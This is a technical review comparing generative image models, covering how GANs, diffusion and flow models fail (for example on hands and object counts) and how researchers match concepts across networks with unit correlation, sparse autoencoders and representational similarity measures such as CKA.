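# Shared concepts and differing failures in generative image models

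## What is being compared: image generators, their concepts and their failures

An image generator is a model that produces pictures from random noise, either alone or together with a written description called a prompt. Researchers have built generators on several different principles. One hypothesis is that training on enough photographs pushes all generators towards a similar internal description of the visual world, despite their different designs. Yet they seem to make different mistakes. Both could be true, but "similar" and "different" can describe a model's internals, its pictures or its errors, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

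### Families of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass, and the other is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN, a series of Nvidia models known for photorealistic faces, is the usual example. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. A penalty during training keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from that distribution also decodes to an image. VAEs tend to produce blurry images on their own, but they are still used as components of larger systems.

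Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training mixes a clean image with random noise to give a × image + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise and lowers b step by step until an image is left. The predicted noise divided by −b gives the score function, the direction of change that makes a noisy image more probable. Flow models learn a path from noise to image. In rectified flow, a common version, the mixture is t × image + (1 − t) × noise, and the network learns the velocity from noise to image, which is image − noise. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two families the dominant approaches in generative modelling.

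Autoregressive models represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict each token from the ones before it, as language models do with text. An early wrong token usually stays in the image, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole image at every step. This is one reason to expect the two designs to fail in different ways.

### The parts of a text-to-image system

In a modern text-to-image system, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. An image autoencoder, often a VAE, translates between pixels and a much smaller compressed version of the image, which reduces the computation needed for high resolution. The generating network sits between them and does the denoising or token prediction. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model, this network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry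 fine detail across. Cross-attention layers connect words to regions of the picture. Many newer systems replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

Developers rarely train every part of an image generator from scratch. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. PixArt-α combines Google's T5 text encoder with an autoencoder from the Stable Diffusion line, and both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use T5 alongside CLIP. Two products from different companies may therefore convert a prompt into the same numbers before their own networks process it.

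### Representations and concepts

Each layer of a network produces a large set of numbers, called activations, from its input. The pattern of these activations is the network's representation of the image or prompt. A concept here is a recurring visual property, such as an object, part, texture or layout, that a researcher can detect in images or activations. To detect concepts in images, researchers often use a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. They commonly use DINOv2, an encoder Meta trained on unlabeled images, to judge generated pictures.

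One way to test whether a generator represents a concept is to use it as a classifier. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) add noise to a photograph and have the model denoise it several times, each time with a different label as the prompt. They classify the photograph by the label that leads to the best denoising. With this method, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were competitive with CLIP on a wide range of classification datasets, though neither had been trained to classify. The models' activations also contain usable information. The method in *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment* (2023) extracts object outlines from Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers without further training.

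These tests set a fairly low bar. They show that information about a concept is present and extractable, but not whether the generator uses it when it produces an image.

### Kinds of failure

The basic division is between images that do not match their prompt and images that would be wrong under any prompt. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026), a classification of defects in generated images, counts green eyes as a mismatch if the prompt asked for blue ones, and misshapen eyes as a defect whatever the prompt. Comparing generators requires a somewhat finer division, because observers need different things to notice different kinds of failure.

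| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A requested or expected concept is missing | A four-step diagram with three steps | The prompt, or many images set against real ones |
| Exaggeration | A concept turns up more often or more strongly than in real images | A blurred background behind nearly every portrait | Many images set against real ones |
| Wrong count or relation | The right things in the wrong number or arrangement, or with each other's attributes | Three cats where the prompt asked for two | The prompt, or a known rule such as five fingers to a hand |
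| Distorted rendering | A malformed object, body part or piece of lettering | Fused fingers | A single image |
| Low-level artefact | Statistical traces in the pixels, often invisible to the eye | A faint regular grid in the fine detail | Signal analysis or a trained detector |

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual blindspots" for omission and exaggeration measured over thousands of images.

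The division of failures into kinds is partly a matter of convention. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether vision-language models understand visible defects, classifies a sixth finger as a count anomaly, a third arm as an anatomy anomaly, and merged parts as impossible connections. Two studies can therefore report different failure profiles for the same model just because they sort the errors differently.

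An experiment supports the distinction between wrong counts and distorted rendering. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model on 5,050 photographs of hands, every one with exactly five fingers. They then used a classifier to set aside generated images too blurred or deformed to count, and a detector to count fingertips in the rest. Depending on the sampling method, between about 11% and 16% of all images showed a clear hand with the wrong number of fingers, and between 2% and 18% were too malformed to count. The two rates did not rise and fall together. With one of the faster samplers, increasing the denoising steps from 25 to 50 cut the malformed images from 9.3% to 7.2% but raised the wrong counts from 14.5% to 16.0%. FID, the standard automatic measure of image quality, tracked the malformed hands closely but the wrong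 counts poorly. A single quality score can therefore hide differences in how models fail.

Current image generators differ in the kinds of requests they miss but share the most common kinds of unrequested errors. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) recorded the two separately over 48 prompts. The requests missed by Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 mostly involved the number of objects, while those missed by Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 mostly involved garbled text. Garbled text and faulty geometry were the two most common unrequested errors for every model.

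### Hands: detection without good drawing

Hands remain hard for image generators to draw. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants looked for defects in 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Of the images that most participants judged free of defects, 136 showed objects or scenes and only 18 showed people or hands. Developers evidently still worry about hands, since the quality checklist in *Mage-Flow* (2026), the report on a new generator, includes a check that each visible hand has exactly five distinct fingers.

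There is decent evidence that generators' failures with hands are not explained by a lack of information about hands. Liang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SDPose*, took the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2 and trained it further to locate 133 points on the human body, 42 of them on the hands. On ordinary photographs, the resulting model scored 72.8 (average precision, out of 100), against 72.7 and 74.4 for two sizes of Sapiens, a specialist model for images of people. On the same photographs repainted in the style of Monet, it beat the larger Sapiens by 48.4 to 44.4. This is suggestive at most, because some of that skill must come from the labelled poses in the extra training, and the score pools hands with faces, feet and bodies. The system in *FSAG* (2026) stays closer to the original generator, leaving Stable Diffusion's weights frozen and training a separate decoder on the activations to mark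 where each finger of a grasping hand would touch an object.

In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) had raters examine 150 images with hands from Stable Diffusion XL, and the raters judged the hands distorted in 62% of them. The researchers then learned a small adjustment to the model's weights, using no new photographs, only a pair of text prompts describing realistic hands with five fingers and badly drawn hands. With the same image prompts and starting noise, the share of distorted hands fell to 22%. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the model had a "latent capability" for better images that it did not use by default, and it is hard to see where else the improvement could have come from.

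Stable Diffusion 2 and XL are different models, however, so the argument still lacks a case where one network does both. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) come close in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 clean photographs of hands, and it still produced hands with missing or extra fingers, sometimes as many as eight. At each denoising step, such a model implicitly predicts the finished image. These predictions varied more during the generation of faulty hands than of good ones, and a cut-off on this variance removed 80% of the faulty hands while keeping 81% of the good ones. The labelled sample was small (88 good hands and 40 faulty ones), and high variance is a sign of instability, not evidence that the network counted the fingers. Still, the network's own predictions contained a sign of faults in images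 that it went on to complete.

Aithal and colleagues also propose a mechanism, based on much simpler data. They trained a model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. The true score function jumps sharply between clusters, but the network learned a smoothed version of it, and the model generated some numbers in the gaps. When they replaced the learned score function with the true one, the stray numbers disappeared. A six-fingered hand would then be a blend between valid hands. This is only an analogy for real hands, but it explains how a model could have good information about the valid cases and still generate something between them.

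*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) reports tests of diffusion models as classifiers on images that diffusion models had generated. Within a model's own domain, the models that were better at generating a kind of composition also tended to be better at recognising it. Hands may well be an exception to this pattern, so the gap between the two abilities has to be measured separately for each concept.

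### Three questions in place of one

The claim that generators share concepts and differ in their failures raises three separate questions: whether models encode the same concepts internally, whether they produce the same images, and whether they fail on the same things.

Models that represent concepts similarly may still produce different images and fail in different ways, because errors can also arise when a model turns its representation into pixels. If two models produce nearly identical images for some inputs, they share the same failures on those inputs. Models could also fail alike without having similar internal representations. Lettering, for example, is difficult for every design because one wrong stroke can spoil a word.

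The most convincing evidence for the first half of the claim would be the same concept in two generators from different families, with separate training data and no parts in common, found by a method that reports no such match for untrained networks. Matches that were no better than chance, or that vanished once the training data no longer overlapped, would count against the claim. Gandikota and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They found single units in StyleGAN that control, for example, the distance between the eyes, used them to make pairs of images, and trained Stable Diffusion to reproduce the change. This shows that a diffusion model can express the concept, but not that it already had a separate representation of it, because the training pairs supplied the concept.

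Testing whether two models fail differently requires knowing how often each model's own runs disagree. Suppose a model fails on any given prompt with a probability of 30%, depending only on the starting noise. Two runs of that model will then disagree on 42% of prompts on average (0.3 × 0.7, twice). Two different models count as failing differently only if they disagree more than repeated runs of each do. The opposite result would be high error consistency, where two models succeed and fail on the same prompts more often than expected from their accuracies alone. Counting errors by category cannot replace this test. Every model in the 48-prompt comparison garbled text, but the category counts do not show whether they garbled it on the same prompts.

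### Shared data and shared parts

Almost every comparison of real generators is weakened by the fact that the models are not independent of one another. Many open models learned from overlapping collections of web images, especially LAION-5B, a public set of more than five billion image-caption pairs. If a concept is rare or badly captioned there, several models can lack it for that reason alone. Shared components also produce shared failures. If a text encoder does not clearly distinguish "a dog on a horse" from "a horse on a dog", every generator that uses it inherits the confusion, and an autoencoder that cannot preserve small lettering limits every network that works on its compressed images.

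The model used to evaluate image generators can also have played a part in training them. Xu and colleagues describe a popular training method, REPA, that pushes the internal activations of a diffusion model towards those of DINOv2, because this speeds up training considerably. Two models trained this way will resemble each other partly because both were trained to match DINOv2, and a researcher may then use DINOv2 to judge their images as well.

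This kind of overlap makes models' internal representations and errors look more alike, which inflates the evidence for shared concepts and hides evidence for different failures. Similar representations are therefore most informative when the models have little in common, while the best evidence for different failures comes from models that have much in common.

Conversely, the same network can appear to have different weaknesses under different sampling settings. When Fu and colleagues changed only the sampling procedure of one trained network, the share of hands too malformed to count ranged from about 2% to 18%. Two companies could therefore run the same network and appear to sell models with different weaknesses. Researchers can attribute a difference in failures to a difference in design only if the sampling settings match, which outsiders usually cannot check for commercial systems.

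## Matching single units and learned concepts across models

If two networks have learned the same concept, each should contain something that responds to it. The simplest candidate is a single unit, which is one channel in one layer. Its output for an image is a small map of where the unit is active. Researchers can match units between networks without first deciding what each one represents. Networks also spread concepts over many units, and finding those concepts requires training another model.

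### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, matched units in three GANs with units in five networks that analyse images. BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and StyleGAN2 from photographs of cats or of horses. The five analysing networks were a ResNet-50 trained to name objects, two versions of DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), the image half of CLIP, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs. The matching works like this:

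1. The GAN generates 1,600 images from random noise, and the researchers record the activation map of every unit for every image.
2. They feed the same images to an analysing network and record its maps.
3. For every possible pair of units, one from each network, they enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one.
4. They compute the correlation between the two units over all images and all positions.
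5. They keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches (K = 5). Such pairs are mutual nearest neighbours.
6. They repeat this with the other analysing networks and keep the GAN units that have a partner in every one of them.
7. Several GAN units may respond to the same thing, so they match the GAN with itself in the same way and merge the units that pair up.

The correlation in step 4 is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

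r = Σ (G − Ḡ)(D − D̄) / √( Σ (G − Ḡ)² × Σ (D − D̄)² )

G and D are the activations of the GAN unit and the other unit at the same position in one image, and Ḡ and D̄ are their averages. The sums run over every position in every image. The result lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the scale of either unit, which matters because activation sizes differ greatly between networks.

About 50 concepts typically remained at the end. For generated images of a tench, a freshwater fish, they included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, and outlines, shading and skin tone. The procedure used no labels for these concepts.

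The matches also improved GAN inversion, which is some evidence that the correlations aren't just a coincidence of the images. GAN inversion means finding the random input for which a GAN reproduces a given photograph. The usual method adjusts the input until the generated image looks similar to the photograph. The researchers also adjusted it so that each matched GAN unit would be active in the same places as its partner was when the analysing network processed the photograph. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised StyleGAN-XL's PSNR, a measure of pixel-level closeness in decibels, from 13.99 to 15.42, which corresponds to roughly 28% less squared error. Matches with DINO alone gave 15.06 and matches with CLIP alone 15.20.

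The reconstructions are still poor. The gain was also less consistent on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, where CLIP's matches alone did better than all the matches together. A comparison with deliberately mismatched units would have strengthened the evidence, although wrong pairs should pull the image away from the photograph. Overall, the test is decent evidence that the matched units carry the same spatial information.

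The matches also worked across different subjects. When the researchers used a photograph of a dog to guide a StyleGAN2 that could only generate cats, it produced a cat in the dog's pose. In other tests, they lowered the target for one or two matched units and searched for a new input, which emptied a glass of beer or removed the food from a plate. Changing the units directly caused visible artefacts in large GANs, so adjusting a matched unit does not cleanly add or remove its concept.

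### What unit matching leaves out

All of these are matches between a generator and an analysing network. Testing the hypothesis about generators requires a match between two generators, which the procedure cannot produce directly because it compares units on the same image, and there is no simple way to make two GANs generate the same image. Matching two generators through a third network is also unreliable, because two units that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the same DINO unit can have any correlation from −0.28 to 1 with each other. In practice, the two correlations would also come from different sets of images, which weakens the link further.

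Using the GAN's own images is a bigger problem for studying failures. If a GAN never draws lettering, a CLIP unit that responds to lettering has nothing to respond to and so has no match. The method can therefore find shared concepts only among things the GAN can already draw, and it cannot reveal what is missing. About 50 concepts is also a small number compared with the thousands of units in each network. The researchers built a separate dictionary for each subject, such as churches or a single breed of dog, so 50 is not a total for the whole GAN, but most units still did not appear in these dictionaries.

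The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation. Every unit has five closest matches, however weak the correlations, so some pairs will be mutual by chance. Requiring a partner in all five analysing networks makes chance matches much less likely. However, even a real correlation can suggest the wrong concept. *Rosetta Neurons* includes a pair of units that seemed to respond to a dog's tongue, but when a dog's tongue was hidden in its mouth, both were still active where the tongue would normally be. The two units may have shared a concept closer to "lower part of a dog's muzzle".

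Shared training data is less of a worry here than in most comparisons, because the researchers found matches for models trained on data other than ImageNet. StyleGAN2 learned from cat and horse images in a different collection, and CLIP learned from captioned web images. BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and four of the five analysing networks did learn from ImageNet, so their agreement could come from the same photographs.

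The main gap was diffusion models, on which the researchers tried the method in 2023 without success. They suspected that the noisy image fed in at each denoising step affects the result more than any single unit does, and that units mostly make small changes to what is already there.

### Matches in larger models

In June 2026, three of the same researchers and a new colleague returned to the problem in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026). They used diffusion models that generate an image in a single step, which probably removes much of the earlier difficulty. They generated 50,000 images spread evenly over ImageNet's categories and passed them through analysing networks from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. A pair of units counted as a match only if each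 was the other's single closest match, which was a stricter rule than in 2023.

Larger models had more matched units, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of matches grew as Nᵃ, where N is the average number of units in the two networks and a is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 units. The formula implies that this 15-fold increase brings four to seven times as many matches, while their share of all units falls to between 26% and 44% of its value in the smallest models.

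The study has the controls that the earlier one lacked. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number of matches did not grow steadily with network size. When the researchers scrambled the image positions for one of the two networks, so that units were no longer compared on the same input, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. This meets one of the conditions for convincing evidence, because the method does not find the same agreement in networks that have learned nothing.

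Dravid and colleagues also tested how much using generated images affects the matches. They matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2, first on real photographs and then on generated images. With enough images, the generated set yielded about 93% as many matches as the photographs, and roughly 80% of all pairs found with either set were found with both. Using generated images therefore seems to have a modest effect for common ImageNet subjects, but the effect could be larger for rare concepts or things the generator draws badly. The test also included no units from the generator itself.

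The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that activated a unit most. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, as models grew, more of the matched units passed this test and fewer of the unmatched ones did. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. When it predicted which of ten new images would activate a unit, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

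It would be easy to read the shrinking share as a sign that large models have less in common. The explanation that Dravid and colleagues propose leads elsewhere. A network has more features to represent than it has units, so it gives the most useful features a unit to themselves and mixes the rest. Suppose the r-th most useful feature has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and let s be the strength of a feature's signal in its best unit relative to everything else mixed into that unit. The network then has to choose the values of s that maximise

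Σ importance × log(1 + s), subject to Σ s ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a muddled feature is worth more than polishing a clean one. At the optimum, every feature that gets any clean signal has the same value of importance / (1 + s), because otherwise the network could gain by shifting capacity from one feature to another. This gives s = (r₀/r)^β − 1, where r₀ is the rank at which the clean signal runs out. Putting this back into the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

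Features below the cut-off are still in the network, but each network mixes them differently. The same model predicts a correlation of s / (1 + s) between the best units for a feature in two networks that represent it equally cleanly. A feature with s = 4 in both would have a correlation of 0.8, while one with s = 0.25 would have a correlation of only 0.2 and would probably go unmatched. Two networks may therefore share a concept even when their units for it don't match. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the derivation assumes that both networks have learned the same features.

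The growth curve calls for caution because the generators differ in family as well as size. The three smallest are all from the Pixel Mean Flow family, while the two larger ones are Sana and FLUX.2 Klein. The comparison with DINOv2 avoids this problem but has only three points. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did not follow the pattern at all, which the researchers attribute to extra constraints on its intermediate layers during training. They also did not match the generators with one another.

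### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed for concepts that a network has spread over many units. It takes the network's activations at some position, a list of perhaps 768 numbers, and rewrites them as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. In the common "TopK" version,

z = TopK( W(a − b) ) and â = zD

Here a is the original list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. D is the dictionary, with one row for each entry in z. Each row is a direction in the network's activations. The reconstruction â is therefore a weighted sum of at most K dictionary directions. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize the difference between a and â.

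The SAE learns directions that recur across many images mainly because the limit on active entries leaves it only a few directions for each position. These directions are often recognisable, such as a colour, a texture or a dog's face. The entries have no labels, so researchers identify each one by looking at the images that activate it most. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the concepts will be ones a person would recognise.

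When researchers compare two networks by training a separate SAE on each, entry 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other. They can search for similar entries afterwards, but some of the differences they find will come from SAE training rather than the networks.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by training the SAEs for several networks together. Each network has its own W and its own D, but all of them use the same list z. At every training step, the program picks one network at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images into z. It then tries to reconstruct the activations of every network from that one z and adds up the errors. If z comes from network i, the quantity to minimise is

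Σⱼ ‖ A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ʲ⁾ ‖

where A⁽ʲ⁾ holds the activations of network j, Z⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the codes from network i, and the sum runs over all the networks. An entry reduces this error most when it stands for the same thing in each of them.

Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (a model trained on images and captions, like CLIP) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The shared list had 6,144 entries. Codes from one network could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, so at least some of the content is common to all three. The joint version explained 77% of the variation in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the classifier's, less than the roughly 80%, 70% and 70% that separate SAEs explained.

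Over 1,000 entries were active equally often in all three networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and the classifier. Another large group was active mainly in two of them, and very few entries were active mainly in one. But two networks can use an entry equally often on different images. Among the 1,000 entries that contributed most to the reconstruction, an entry active in DINOv2 was active at the same place in both other networks only about 27% of the time. The figure was 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the classifier. For the hundred or so most important entries, agreement was 50% to 80%.

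This suggests that the networks share some concepts closely and many others more loosely, which is consistent with the single-unit results. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most important concepts are the most widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63 between an entry's importance and the number of times all three networks activated it together. Some of that correlation probably comes from how they measure importance. Their measure rises with an entry's average activation, and an entry that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three networks at once.

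Another test is whether the shared concepts also appear in SAEs trained on one network alone. By a fairly loose standard (a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the two directions), 38% of the classifier's entries had a counterpart, as did 26% of DINOv2's and 23% of SigLIP's, compared with none of the random directions. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the unmatched entries as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. The joint objective could equally have created some of them because they are useful for translating between networks. Entries that all three networks activated together most often were more likely to have a counterpart, so they are the safest evidence of shared concepts.

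Of the few entries that belonged to only one network, some of DINOv2's responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, to tilted views or to the corners of boxes. One of SigLIP's responded to both star shapes and the written word "star", which makes sense for a model that learned from captions. A joint dictionary can therefore show which concepts one network has and another lacks. The same comparison would be useful for studying how generators differ in their failures, although none of the three networks here generates images.

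### Dictionaries inside diffusion models

Researchers have also trained SAEs on the activations of diffusion models. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) found recognisable visual features at different layers and denoising steps. It examined more than one diffusion architecture, largely by testing how well small classifiers worked on each model's features. *TIDE* (2025) adapts SAEs to diffusion transformers and accounts for how activations change between denoising steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) found that the concepts active at the first step already predict the rough layout of the finished image. Changing concepts early could alter that layout, while changing them in the middle steps mainly affected style.

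These three studies provide evidence that diffusion models contain recognisable concepts, but they do not show that two generators contain the same ones, because none of them trains a shared dictionary on two generators. The blindspot study by Bohacek and colleagues uses one SAE dictionary for several generators, but applies it to features of the finished images, so it compares the models' outputs rather than their internal representations.

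A joint dictionary for two diffusion models looks feasible. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model takes an image as input, so researchers could add the same noise to the same photograph, feed it to both models and record the activations at the same noise level. The dictionary could then also include concepts that a generator never draws, which unit matching cannot find. However, the useful concepts seem to change during denoising, so the result might depend on which step the researchers chose. Including a GAN would be harder, because researchers would first have to find an input that reproduces each photograph, and this worked badly for StyleGAN-XL even with help from matched units.

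### Moving a concept from one model to another

If two models encode a concept in the same way, a direction that controls the concept in one model should also control it in the other, after a translation between their activations. This test is stricter than a correlation because the direction has to change what the second model does.

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the difference between safe and unsafe content from a language model to an image generator. They gave a language model, such as Llama 3.1, 1,000 pairs of prompts that described nearly the same scene, one version harmless and the other not. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two versions to get a "safety direction". They then ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the image generator's text encoder, and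 fitted a simple map from the language model's activations to the encoder's. They used this map to translate the safety direction, and added the result to the text encoder's output for each prompt.

The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, over 4,703 prompts chosen because they tend to produce such images. The last row uses a direction from Llama 3.1 and a linear map.

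| Direction added | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Learned in the generator's own text encoder | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Translated from Llama 3.1 | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |

The translated direction did almost as well as one learned in the generator's own text encoder, although the map between the models was fitted without any unsafe examples. Directions from two other language models, Mistral and Qwen3.5, gave broadly similar results. This is good evidence for the two FLUX models, because a random direction made hardly any difference there.

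The results for the other two generators are less clear, because a random direction also removed over 40% of their unsafe images. It did so partly by damaging the images. On Qwen-Image, the score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.332 to 0.279. The translated direction removed more unsafe images and kept that score at 0.319, so it carried information that the random direction did not. A stricter map that could only rotate the activations reduced the unsafe share on Z-Image-Turbo to 0.2%, but image quality collapsed (its FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5, where lower is better).

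Poppi and colleagues connect their results to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. However, they moved directions from language models into text encoders, never from one image generator to another. The text encoders of Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo belong to the Qwen family of language models, and the T5 encoder in FLUX.1 also learned from text. A way of representing prompts carries over, but the network that draws the picture is unchanged, and the experiment does not test whether two such networks represent anything alike.

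Within those limits, concept directions seem to be portable, and probably not only for safety. Poppi and colleagues used the same method to remove particular celebrities and brands from FLUX.1 Schnell's images, but they show only selected examples of these removals and report no overall success rate.

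## Comparing whole representations

Two networks can share a concept without having matching units, so researchers also compare which images produce similar activations within each network. Two photographs of dogs may produce similar activations in both networks, and a car very different ones, even if the networks' individual units respond to different things. Representational similarity is the degree to which these relations between images match across two networks. Measuring it requires only the activations of both networks for the same set of images.

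### The similarity measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of images. Let aᵢ be the first network's activations for image i, minus their average over all the images, and let bᵢ be the same for the second network. The similarity of images i and j is Kᵢⱼ = aᵢ · aⱼ in the first network and Lᵢⱼ = bᵢ · bⱼ in the second. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over all pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1.

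The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the images closest to each other. (The neighbours here are images, whereas in unit matching they were units.) For each image i, let S(i) be its k closest images in the first network and T(i) its k closest in the second. The score is the average share they have in common:

score = average over i of |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

CKNNA (centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) combines the two. It has the same form as CKA, but the sum in the numerator includes a pair of images i and j only if j is among the k closest images to i in both networks. Each sum under the square root covers one network and includes a pair if j is among the k closest images to i in that network.

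Suppose that three networks each describe an image with a single number:

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Poodle | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Van | 12 | 12 | 31 |

In network B, the poodle and the cat have swapped places. All three animals have a different nearest neighbour than in A, while the car and the van keep theirs, so the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is 2/5. With one number per image, CKA is the squared correlation. Subtracting the averages gives −5, −4, −2, 4, 7 for A and −5, −2, −4, 4, 7 for B, so CKA is 106² / (110 × 110) = 0.93. It stays high because the gap between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variation in both networks. Network C has the opposite pattern. Every image has the same nearest neighbour as in A, but the animals are in reverse order and much further apart.

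| Comparison | Nearest neighbours (k = 1) | CKA | CKNNA (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| A with C | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

These scores mean little without a chance level, which is the average score after randomly re-pairing the images between the networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for two of these chance levels. For m images, the chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is k / (m − 1). For CKA it is √(d₁d₂) / (m − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two networks use. Both chance levels are 0.25 in the example, so a score of 0.40 shows little agreement.

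Rotating a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes none of the three scores. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which k images are closest, not on how close they are. CKA takes into account how similar every pair of images is, but large differences between unlike images can outweigh small ones. Because every score averages over many images, a concept that matters in only a few has little influence. Two networks could score highly on photographs of people even if only one of them distinguished five fingers from six.

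### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data with different objectives. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, and better networks recover more of that world from them.

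Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose training narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large ones from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways.

They also derive the convergence for an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, its representation f satisfies

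f(x) · f(y) = log( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ) + constant

where P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. The right-hand side depends only on how often things co-occur. If every event in the world produced exactly one distinct image and one distinct sentence, these probabilities would be the same for images as for sentences, and a network that learned from images would end up with the same similarities as one that learned from text. Real captions leave out most of a picture, so the result does not strictly apply, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The derivation also says nothing about denoising, which is how diffusion models learn.

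"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" made its main measurement on images by comparing 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, checking how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours two models had in common. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another. But none of the 78 generates images from noise, though the masked autoencoders (MAE) come closest. Sixty are ResNets, an older type of network, trained by contrastive learning, many of them on artificial images. The comparison between weak and strong models is therefore partly a comparison between small networks trained on artificial images and large transformers trained on photographs.

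Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, scoring each pair of models by its best-matching layers. Better language models were more similar to vision models, and longer captions increased the similarity. The highest score was 0.16. Chance for a single pair of layers is about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but about 84% of each image's neighbours still differ between the two networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

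They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend towards convergence, even among models of the same kind. They prefer nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That argument is reasonable, but their main results still come from the measure that showed convergence most clearly.

If the hypothesis is right and models converge on an accurate picture of reality, Huh and colleagues expect false outputs to become rarer with scale, provided that the training data are varied enough. The remaining failures of large generators would then come mostly from gaps in the data, and different developers may well share those gaps.

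### Disputes over the evidence

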